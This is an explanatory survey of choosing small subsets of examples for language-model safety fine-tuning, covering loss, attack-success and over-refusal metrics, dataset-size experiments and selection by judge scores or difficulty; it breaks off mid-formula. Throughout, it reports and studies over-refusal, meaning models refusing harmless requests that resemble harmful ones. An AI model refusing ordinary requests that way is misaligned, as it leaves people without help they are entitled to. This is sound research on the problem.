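# Choosing a small subset of examples for safety fine-tuning

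## What is selected, from what, and how safety is measured

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Each training example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. Sets of these examples typically range in size from 20,000 to more than 300,000, according to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They are also often repetitive, so researchers look for a small subset that trains the model as well as the full set does. The full set of candidates is the pool, the number of examples one may keep is the budget, and the rule or algorithm that chooses them is the selector.

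### How an example changes a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After its initial training on huge amounts of ordinary text, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt $x$ and a finished answer $y$, and the training program adjusts the model to make that answer more likely.

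The loss measures how unlikely the answer still is. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, write it as

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training changes), $d$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ after seeing the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.9 it is about 0.11.

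The gradient of the loss measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch. The intuition behind selection is that an answer the model would have given anyway has a low loss and usually barely moves the weights, while two near-copies push them the same way twice.

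A safety example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe answer. In one of the 2,483 pairs from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, an early study of how much safety data a model needs, the prompt asks for steps to steal from Starbucks and the answer declines. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) sorts that collection into four types: refusals of harmful prompts, safe but compliant answers to harmful prompts, normal answers to harmless prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts. In its example of the last type, a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robbery gets a lecture about robbery being illegal. A safety dataset can therefore contain examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

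That wrong lesson is over-refusal, which means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse the programming question "How to kill a python process" because it contains the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse prompts that only look harmful. Over-refusal examples counter this by pairing such harmless prompts with helpful answers. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 15,000 of these examples across 44 categories. The answers point out the safe and unsafe readings of the request, address the safe one in detail and caution against the unsafe one.

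### Why cut the set down

The obvious reason to train on a small subset is to save computing time. Li and colleagues needed 0.99 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train on 2,400 examples. They reported 11.5 GPU-hours for TRIDENT and 289.2 for WildJailbreak, two larger safety sets, using each set's own training procedure. But 11.5 GPU-hours costs little, so for a model of this size (8 billion weights), saving computing time is a weak argument by itself unless the pool is enormous.

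Over-refusal is a better reason to use a small set. Pham and colleagues found that adding more safety examples brought shrinking gains in safety and more refusals of harmless prompts. Training on safety data can also weaken other abilities, though a smaller set helps only modestly with this. Li and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. It scored 68.4% before safety training, 66.3% after training on TRIDENT-Edge (19,000 examples), and 66.9% after training on their own 2,400 examples, so most of the loss remained with the smaller set.

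Labelling can also be expensive. Shi and colleagues, for example, had clinicians review 25,000 medical answers. A selector reduces this cost only if it can choose among prompts before anyone has written or checked the answers, and some selectors need the answers first.

The idea that about 1,000 curated examples can suffice goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, including 600 from the websites Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 200 written by the researchers. Human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. LIMA did not establish this for safety. Only 13 of the examples involved toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. *Revisiting the Superficial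 Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) also challenges LIMA's general claim, describing a smaller model, trained on the same 1,000 examples, whose answers to maths problems won style comparisons even though many were wrong.

### Two selection problems

In one selection problem, the selector chooses which examples to train on from a pool of safety examples. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) poses this problem for a developer who is fine-tuning a model for a particular task. The developer has task data, the ordinary examples for that task, and may add $K$ examples from the safety pool so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Pham and colleagues added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions.

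When the pool is the task data itself, the selector leaves out examples that weaken refusals. Shi and colleagues had a language model grade 100,000 patient questions with their answers, and it rated only 27.68% of the pairs as relatively safe. The rest had visibly flawed answers, but seemingly harmless data can also erode safety. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes filtering out individual tokens rather than whole examples.

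Researchers often use the same scores to choose safety examples and to filter task examples, but mistakes have different consequences. Choosing a poor safety example wastes one of the limited places in the subset. A mistake in filtering task data either keeps an example that weakens the model's refusals or removes one the model needed to learn its task.

### The formal problem, and why nobody solves it directly

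Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, give a definition that carries over to safety examples. Let $D$ be the pool, $S$ a subset of $k$ examples, and $f_S$ and $f_D$ the models that result from training on each. Let $E$ be a score on separate test prompts, higher being better. The aim is to find

$$S \subset D,\quad |S| = k,\quad \text{such that}\quad E(f_S) \ge E(f_D) - \varepsilon$$

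where $\varepsilon$ is the drop one is willing to accept. When the safety examples go in alongside task data, both models also train on the task data.

Trying every subset is infeasible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and at one second per training run, the search would take over 500,000 years. The number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from 20,000 has more than 1,700 digits.

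Selectors therefore replace the real goal with something easier to compute. Some score each example by its loss or gradient, some cover as many kinds of request as possible, and some pick candidates that resemble a small "query set", a sample of the behaviour the developer wants. Any of these can fail to track the real goal. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ranked candidates by their distance from a query set, using several distance measures, and trained a model on 500 examples from each distance band. With a distance based on gradients, the nearest band gave the lowest loss on the query set for every task. But training on the nearest band by plain text similarity gave better test scores in four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the query set.

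Those tests covered tasks such as maths and code. For safety there is a further gap, because the loss measures the probability the model assigns to one particular written refusal, while safety in use depends on what the model itself writes.

### Measuring harm and over-refusal

The standard measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers unsafely. The crudest way to grade thousands of answers is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any answer without one as unsafe. Other methods use a safety classifier, which is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or a model judge. A model judge is a general language model given the prompt, the answer and written grading instructions.

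Automated evaluators often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under the GCG attack. A human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The older model had the higher attack success rate under one classifier and the newer model did under another, although only the second difference was statistically significant. With a judge that graded harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff for success from 3 to 5 lowered the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a larger reversal. Under a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against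 Claude 3.5 Sonnet; under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

So ASRs from different papers are comparable only if the judge, the cutoff and the test prompts match. Large gaps are more reliable. Under all eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators, a second, much stronger attack scored at least 58 points above GCG. A selector that cuts the ASR from 59% to 14% would probably look good under any reasonable judge, but one that cuts it from 8.7% to 7.8% might not. Checking the judge against people also helps. Shi and colleagues did this on a sample of medical answers, and the judge's safe-or-unsafe labels matched the clinicians' 88.8% of the time.

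A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on ASR, so researchers also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 harmful counterparts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues labelled the answers by hand, because refusals vary a lot in form and some answers refuse first and then help anyway. Llama 2, as Meta first released it, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *FalseReject*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a middle class for answers that help while avoiding the risky part, and counts them as acceptable for both harmful and harmless prompts.

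Some researchers fold both rates into one number. Li and colleagues take $R$ as 100% minus the average unsafe rate and $P$ as 100% minus the average over-refusal rate, and report

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This average is closer to the worse of the two, so the model that refuses everything gets zero. It can also hide a trade-off, because a model may score higher on $F_1$ while answering more harmful prompts, provided it refuses fewer harmless ones.

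### What to compare a subset with

A score for a selected subset means little without two comparisons. Training on the full pool shows what was lost by using fewer examples, and training on a random subset of the same size shows whether the selection method helped. Li and colleagues' results for one Llama 3.1 model illustrate this. Their final set, LIS, is half safety examples from TRIDENT-Edge and half over-refusal examples.

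| Training set | Examples | Average unsafe rate | Average over-refusal rate | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Selected safety examples only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |
| Random from TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.3 |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
| Random from WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |

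Training on the selected safety examples, an eighth of TRIDENT-Edge, gives almost the same unsafe rate as training on the full set. A random eighth does nearly as well and causes slightly less over-refusal. The pool was redundant, and the selector added little at this budget. LIS ranks first because of its over-refusal half, which also gives it a higher unsafe rate than the random subset. With 1,200 examples from a sister pool, the same selector did beat random choice on every safety test. On WildJailbreak, a random subset of 2,400 examples falls well short of the full set, so a good selector would have room to improve on random choice.

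Random choice can also do badly. When Zhang and colleagues tested DataRx on a Llama 3 model, adding 1% safety examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 59.23% with random examples and 13.70% with those DataRx selected.

One random draw is not enough for a baseline, because results vary between draws. Pham and colleagues repeated theirs ten times, and with 150 added examples the ASR was 27.4%, give or take 3.7 points. A selector compared with a single unlucky draw could therefore appear several points better than it is. Nayak and colleagues found that random subsets often match or beat popular selectors on general tasks. They also recommend a comparison with the model before any fine-tuning, which many papers omit. In some of their settings, even the strongest selectors did not improve on that model.

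## How many safety examples a model needs

An early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), found that several popular models trained only to follow instructions would readily write harmful content. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, to a Llama model's fine-tuning data made the model much safer, and it did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones. Li and colleagues estimated that this began at about 2,000 examples.

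Later experiments test more dataset sizes between a few hundred and a few thousand examples, and some go far outside that range. They all matter for selection because a selector can only help at sizes where the choice of examples still makes a difference.

### A few hundred among 20,000

Pham and colleagues measured how safety changes with the number of randomly chosen safety examples. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, plus a random draw from the 2,483 pairs that Bianchi's team had built. They gave the model 700 harmful prompts, and a scoring model rated each answer from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). A second test measured the ASR on harmful prompts reworked to get past a model's refusals.

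| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Harm score (0–4) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 250 examples produce about four-fifths of the total improvement in the harm score. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples lowers the score by only 0.07, no more than the two margins of error combined.

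The score also falls slowly at first. The first 50 examples lower it by 0.21, the next 50 by 0.32 and the 50 after that by 0.36. One possible reason is that the data was processed in batches of 128, so with only 50 safety examples in the mix, most batches contained none. With 250, the average batch had between one and two.

This curve can be used to estimate how many examples a selector saves. Suppose a selector lowers the harm score at 150 examples from 1.48 to 1.2. According to the table, about 50 extra random examples would have done the same. That saving matters little if safety examples are cheap, but it may be worthwhile if clinicians have to write or check each one. At 1,000 examples, no selector can lower the harm score much further on this pool.

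### From 600 to 1,800

Li and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 model that had already learned to follow instructions from 52,000 Alpaca examples but had no safety training. They then trained it on safety examples alone, taken from TRIDENT-Edge, in sets of 600 to 1,800. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,600, and remained at 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They concluded that the model had essentially converged by 1,000 examples.

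The flat part of that curve is based on very few unsafe answers. Of 2,000 harmful test prompts, the model answered 55 unsafely after training on 600 examples, 20 after 1,000 and 14 after 1,600. The prompts also came from TRIDENT-Edge itself, which makes them easier than attacks unlike any the model has seen. Because the number of passes and the batch size stayed the same, larger sets also meant more training, with about 150 weight updates for 600 examples and 400 for 1,600. Some of the gain may come from the extra updates rather than the extra examples.

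The over-refusal rate stayed steady across the sweep, but it may have already risen by 600 examples, where the sweep begins. The steady rate therefore doesn't show that safety examples are harmless to ordinary users. When trained with somewhat stronger settings, the same starting model refused about half the harmless prompts on five outside benchmarks, whether it was trained on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples or all 19,000.

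The number of examples needed from a pool also depends on the model. On WildJailbreak, Llama was clearly safer with all 262,000 examples than with a random 2,400. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, the average unsafe rate was 10.2% with the random subset and 10.1% with the full set. On TRIDENT-Edge, by contrast, using the full set instead of a subset lowered Qwen's unsafe rate from 5.1% to 2.8% but barely changed Llama's.

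### Ten examples for a reasoning model

The largest reductions are in safety sets for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeChain had 40,000 examples, while three later sets have about 1,000 each: DirectRefusal, which uses short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal; STAR-1, which includes only highly rated examples; and R1-ACT, whose reasoning first assesses whether the request is harmful.

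Safety training can severely damage a model's reasoning, which is a strong reason to use fewer examples. When Xie and colleagues trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on the 1,000 examples of DirectRefusal, its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They also tried subsets of several sizes, including 100, 300 and 600 examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the subsets grew.

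They then trained the model on just 10 examples from each set. In the table below, the safe-answer rate is averaged over three tests of harmful requests. BeaverTails is a fourth such test, and the last column comes from XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Training set | Examples | Safe answers | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
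| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 56.2% |

Ten examples are enough to make this model refuse most harmful requests, but they also make it refuse about half or more of the harmless ones, none of which it refused before. A thousand examples fix this for R1-ACT but not for DirectRefusal or STAR-1. R1-ACT's full set includes reasoning that concludes a request is not harmful, whereas the ten sampled examples were all harmful requests.

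Xie and colleagues report one result for each set of ten examples and don't show how much results vary between draws. With only ten examples, another draw could give quite different results, so the ranking of the three small sets means little. The jump from 38.3% to around 90% is too large to attribute to a lucky draw, and it appears with all three sets.

### Does fine-tuning activate what the model already knows?

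Xie and colleagues favour the R1-ACT team's explanation that a model learns which requests are harmful during its initial training on huge amounts of text, and that safety fine-tuning only activates this knowledge. On this account, further examples with the same pattern add little once the knowledge is active. The explanation is similar to the idea behind LIMA, that a thousand good examples can teach a model how to present what it already knows.

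s1.1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, that was further trained to reason at length. On the same three tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives safe answers 82.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for s1.1-7B. The reasoning training seems to have suppressed the original model's tendency to refuse, and ten examples may have been enough to restore it. Restoring this tendency is much easier than teaching a model to refuse in the first place.

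If so, models with earlier safety training should need fewer examples. Pham and colleagues' tests on other models offer slight evidence for this. After training with 100 random safety examples, Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80, while Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, had 0.83. However, a Mistral model scored 0.72, which doesn't fit the pattern neatly. And without each model's score with zero safety examples, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the 100 examples.

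The number ten also does not apply when a developer is training a model for a particular job. Xie and colleagues' ten examples were the entire training set. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the training set also included 20,000 examples that taught the model to comply, and 50 safety examples made only a small difference.

The activation account is weakest in its claim that the examples activate knowledge. A model that had regained its knowledge of which requests are harmful should refuse those and answer the rest, but the models trained on ten examples refused 48% to 70% of the harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues found stock phrases from the safety sets in the answers, such as "I should not answer this question". The examples seem to have activated something more like a habit of refusing based on how a request looks, which Xie and colleagues call "surface-level" safety. The habit was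 also uneven across tests. The model trained on all of R1-ACT was safe 98.4% of the time on three tests but gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the BeaverTails prompts.

However, safety-trained models do seem to know enough already to recognize some harmless requests, if they first have to explain what the requests mean. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had safety-trained chat models explain each request before answering it, without any further training. Gemma 7B then answered 68% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 52%, and complied with no more of the harmful ones.

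They then built this into a training set of 2,000 examples, 200 of which were refusals of harmful requests. One version of the set used plain refusals, and the other put a short written reflection on what the user was asking for before each refusal. LLaMA-2-70B answered 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on plain refusals. When trained with reflections written by GPT-4, it answered 96% and still complied with none of the harmful prompts. Reflections that the models wrote themselves before fine-tuning also reduced over-refusal, but by less. The number of safety examples was the same throughout. So a model can have the relevant knowledge but not use it when trained on plain refusals, and adding more of them would be the wrong remedy.

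Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights. All three safety scores matched the untrained model's to the last decimal, which suggests the run hardly changed the model, perhaps because of its settings. The same method brought the average to 98.7% when the model had first reworded the examples itself. These results are a reason to be careful with example counts, since ten examples with one training recipe did far more than about a thousand with another.

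### Where more data keeps helping

Some curves do not flatten early, which suggests that activation is not the full explanation. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images as well as text. For these models, a harmless request can become dangerous when paired with a particular image, such as a request for help planning an event alongside a photo of a riot. Their dataset has 53,101 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a request with an image and two answers, one marked as better, and training teaches the model to favour the better answer.

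The average share of harmless answers over eight safety tests was 87.90% with 1,000 pairs, 91.35% with 5,000, 93.21% with 10,000, 95.85% with 20,000 and 96.89% with the full set. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement between 1,000 pairs and the full set was achieved with 20,000 pairs. The share of harmful answers was almost four times as high with 1,000 pairs (12.1%) as with the full set (3.1%).

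However, Wu and colleagues had already fine-tuned the 1,000-pair model on 20,000 examples from the same dataset. That fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average from 71.49% to 87.14%, and the first 1,000 pairs then added less than one point. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on JailBreaKV, a test of attacks designed to get around refusals, from 72.50% to 54.29%. Preference training on the full set later raised that score to 85.00%. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, started at 92.03% and dropped slightly after fine-tuning on the first 20,000 examples.

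The model may need so many examples because it has to learn something new. The dataset includes 10,115 cases where the same text appears with two images, one making the request safe and the other making it unsafe, and a general habit of refusing cannot get both right. A more mundane explanation is that the model trained on each pair only once, at a low learning rate (the size of each update), so 1,000 pairs may have changed the model too little. Repeating 1,000 pairs until the model had made as many updates as it does on the full set would distinguish between these explanations.

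Over-refusal in this experiment rose from 4.06% at 1,000 pairs to 8.86% at 20,000, then fell to 6.26% on the full set. Safe requests make up 46% of the data, so a larger set also contained more examples of when to answer. The 2023 warning that more safety data increases over-refusal applies to sets made mostly of refusals.

A thousand examples may also be too few in chemistry. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with models that read molecular structures and write laboratory procedures. As they added training examples, the attack success rate fell and began to level off at around 2,000. Those examples include permitted questions about hazardous molecules and ordinary chemistry tasks as well as harmful requests, so the total is not comparable with 2,000 refusals.

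The extra examples had opposite effects on two kinds of over-refusal, which a single over-refusal figure would have hidden. The model refused fewer permitted questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for ordinary, safe procedures. With text-only requests and the full training set of 3,052 examples, Omni-Mol, the main model in the study, attempted none of the harmful requests, down from 50%. It also refused 15.6% of the ordinary tasks, up from none.

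### The mix matters as well as the count

The effect of a safety example depends on the rest of the training set. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) saw this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* while training a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion weights. They expanded their harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and produced 1,539 refusals, several for many of the prompts, but left the number of general examples at 200. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. When they raised the number of general examples to 1,700, over-refusal dropped to 23.5%, but safety fell from 100% to 87.5%, or two unsafe answers on a test of 16 prompts.

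They then varied only the general data, from 10% of the mix to 60%, while keeping the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers, which included extra cases of people in crisis. They did a separate training run for each of the six mixes.

Safety stayed at 100% with up to 30% general data, then fell to 93.8% at 40% and 87.5% at 50%, and returned to 93.8% at 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 8.8% at 40% and 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40% general data.

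The fall in over-refusal is the best-supported of these results. The model wrongly refused 11 of 34 harmless prompts at one end of the range and 2 or 3 in the middle. The rise at 60% is a difference of two prompts, and the dip in safety is a difference of one or two out of 16, with a single training run at each point. Menezes and colleagues treat the best range as exploratory. The scan also changed the amount of data along with the share, from about 200 general examples at 10% to about 2,700 at 60%, so either change could have reduced the over-refusal.

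Over-refusal examples, which are harmless requests that look dangerous, also seem to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, and fewer of them are needed. With 1,200 safety examples and no over-refusal examples, Li and colleagues' model refused 12.0% of the harmless prompts in the validation set. Adding 600 over-refusal examples cut that to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 cut it to 1.4%. The unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.45% with 600 and to 1.10% with 1,200. The validation prompts came from the same generating process as the added examples, so the improvement on other harmless requests is probably smaller.

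A low share of refusals in the training set doesn't guarantee that a model will answer harmless prompts either. Plain refusals made up only 10% of Si and colleagues' training set, but LLaMA-2-70B still failed to answer 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Comparing a small selected subset with the full pool is complicated because the number of safety examples also affects the share of refusals in the training data. If a developer cuts 2,000 safety examples to 200 and leaves the task data unchanged, that share falls, and over-refusal may fall with it even if the 200 were chosen at random. Adding a random subset of the same size to the same task data, as a baseline, helps separate this effect from the effect of selection.

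## Ranking examples by quality or difficulty

The simplest selectors score each example and keep the $k$ examples with the highest scores. To change the subset size, a developer only has to move the cutoff. But these selectors score each example without accounting for the others they keep. If the pool contains forty near-copies of a well-written refusal, all forty score highly and take up forty of the $k$ places.

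The number usually stands for quality, meaning how good the written answer is, or difficulty, meaning how poorly the model currently predicts that answer. The two can conflict, for example when a harmful request in the pool is mistakenly paired with a harmful answer. A quality ranking should put that example near the bottom, but if the model already refuses such requests, a difficulty ranking would put it near the top because the model would assign the harmful answer a very low probability.

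### Grading with a model judge

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples in Alpaca for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights on them. With GPT-4 as judge, these models beat those trained on all of Alpaca across four sets of test instructions, and also beat those trained on a random subset of the same size. Three human raters compared the larger models on 160 prompts. They preferred the model trained on the high-scoring subset 63 times and the one trained on all of Alpaca 33 times, with 64 ties.

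Most of the benefit seems to have come from removing bad examples. When Chen and colleagues trained on only 3,000 or 6,000 of the high-scoring examples, the models got worse, so more data still helped as long as it was good. Alpaca's answers came from an older model and contained many errors, so a safety set with few errors would gain less from such a filter. Even on Alpaca, the smaller model scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the selected examples (38.8%) than after training on the full set (40.9%), though it scored higher than with the random subset (36.9%).

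The filter also removed some kinds of example more than others. Chen and colleagues searched for the names of programming languages and found 718 coding examples in Alpaca, of which only 85 survived. The filter removed 88.16% of the coding examples, compared with 82.25% of the whole set, which cut coding's share of the data by a third. The model trained on the filtered data did at least as well as the original on 22 of 29 skills in one test set. It did worse on the other seven, including coding, and Chen and colleagues attribute the coding result to the missing examples. The evidence for this is thin, because the same model scored slightly higher than the original on HumanEval, a standard coding test (12.2% against 11.7%). Safety data could still be affected in this way, because a single cutoff ignores categories. If a judge tends to give lower grades to answers about one kind of harm, the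 filter will remove more of those examples, even if nobody intended it.

### How STAR-1 got to 1,000 examples

Accuracy is a poor criterion for refusals because they contain few claims to check. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used criteria better suited to safety when they built the 1,000-example set for reasoning models that Xie and colleagues later cut to ten examples.

To make the pool diverse, Wang and colleagues first collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, covering eight categories such as self-harm, privacy and crime. People had written some of the requests, and others came from models or templates. They then removed near-duplicates by comparing word sequences, word frequencies and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This eliminated 92% of the collection before any grading, leaving 40,961 requests. They also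 left out requests that fitted none of the eight categories. According to the extended version, *STAR-1* (2025), these included borderline cases where people disagree about whether a request is harmful.

For the next step, policy-based reasoning, Wang and colleagues wrote a policy for each category, with an objective and rules for responding. They gave each request and its policy to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which generated its reasoning and then an answer. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. The reasoning identifies the harassment policy as relevant, cites the rule against threatening individuals and concludes that the model should refuse.

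The last step was selection. GPT-4o graded every example from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe and helpful, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. To get from there to 1,000, Wang and colleagues thinned out the most common sources and categories. Let $p_s(x)$ be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as $x$, let $p_c(x)$ be the share in the same category, and let $\bar p_s$ and $\bar p_c$ be the average shares. Each example gets the value

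$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_s(x)\,p_c(x) & \text{if } p_s(x) \ge \bar p_s \text{ and } p_c(x) \ge \bar p_c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They repeatedly removed the example with the highest value until 1,000 remained. For instance, if a quarter of the examples came from one source and a fifth belonged to one category, an example with both would have a value of 0.05. Only examples with full marks from the judge qualified, and the balancing rule determined which of those were kept. The resulting subset was more balanced than the pool but still uneven, because some categories had few examples with full marks.

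### What the STAR-1 comparisons isolate

Wang and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on several datasets. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four tests and, for the larger model, the average score on five reasoning tests. SafeChain is the earlier safety dataset of 40,000 examples with written reasoning.

| Training set | Safe answers, 1.5B | Safe answers, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
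|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with medium scores | 76.0% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

The top-scoring examples beat the medium-scoring ones by 14.3 points on the smaller model and 9.4 on the larger. This is good evidence that the judge's scores track something useful. It doesn't show how much better selecting by score is than selecting at random, because the table doesn't include a set of 1,000 random examples from the same pool of 40,961. The medium set had an average score of 7.7, and if the pool's average was higher, a random set would probably have beaten the medium one. The comparison with SafeChain doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because the two sets also differ in their requests,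 reasoning and answers.

The written reasoning seems to have mattered more than the filter. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the STAR-1 examples, the share of safe answers fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the smaller model and from 93.3% to 79.2% for the larger. Both drops exceed the gap between top and medium scores. The effect was reversed for chat models that don't reason at length. A chat model with 7 billion weights gave 97.5% safe answers after training without the reasoning and 93.8% after training with it. Giving each example a single grade for all models can't reflect this difference.

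The exact choice of examples may also matter little, since Xie and colleagues' model refused harmful requests almost as often after fine-tuning on ten STAR-1 examples as on all 1,000.

Grading examples one at a time also can't show what a pool is missing. Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, and models trained on it refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts. To reduce these refusals, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, and added up to 915 of these with helpful answers. Across two models, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, with partial refusals counting as half. The share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

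Training a model with 8 billion weights on the small set took only 45 minutes on eight GPUs. But before Wang and colleagues could pick the 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to answer about 41,000 requests and GPT-4o had to grade the results.

### Difficulty scores

A difficulty score comes from the model the developer is training, so it doesn't need a judge. The reasoning for ranking by difficulty is that a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway.

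Perplexity is the simplest such score. It is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{PPL}(x,y) = e^{\ell(\theta;\,x,y)}$$

If the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The selector keeps the examples with the highest perplexity.

Confidence and variability follow an example through training. Suppose the model goes through the data $E$ times. After pass $e$, let $q_e$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity. Confidence $\mu$ is the average of these values and variability $\sigma$ is their standard deviation:

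$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} q_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(q_e-\mu)^2}$$

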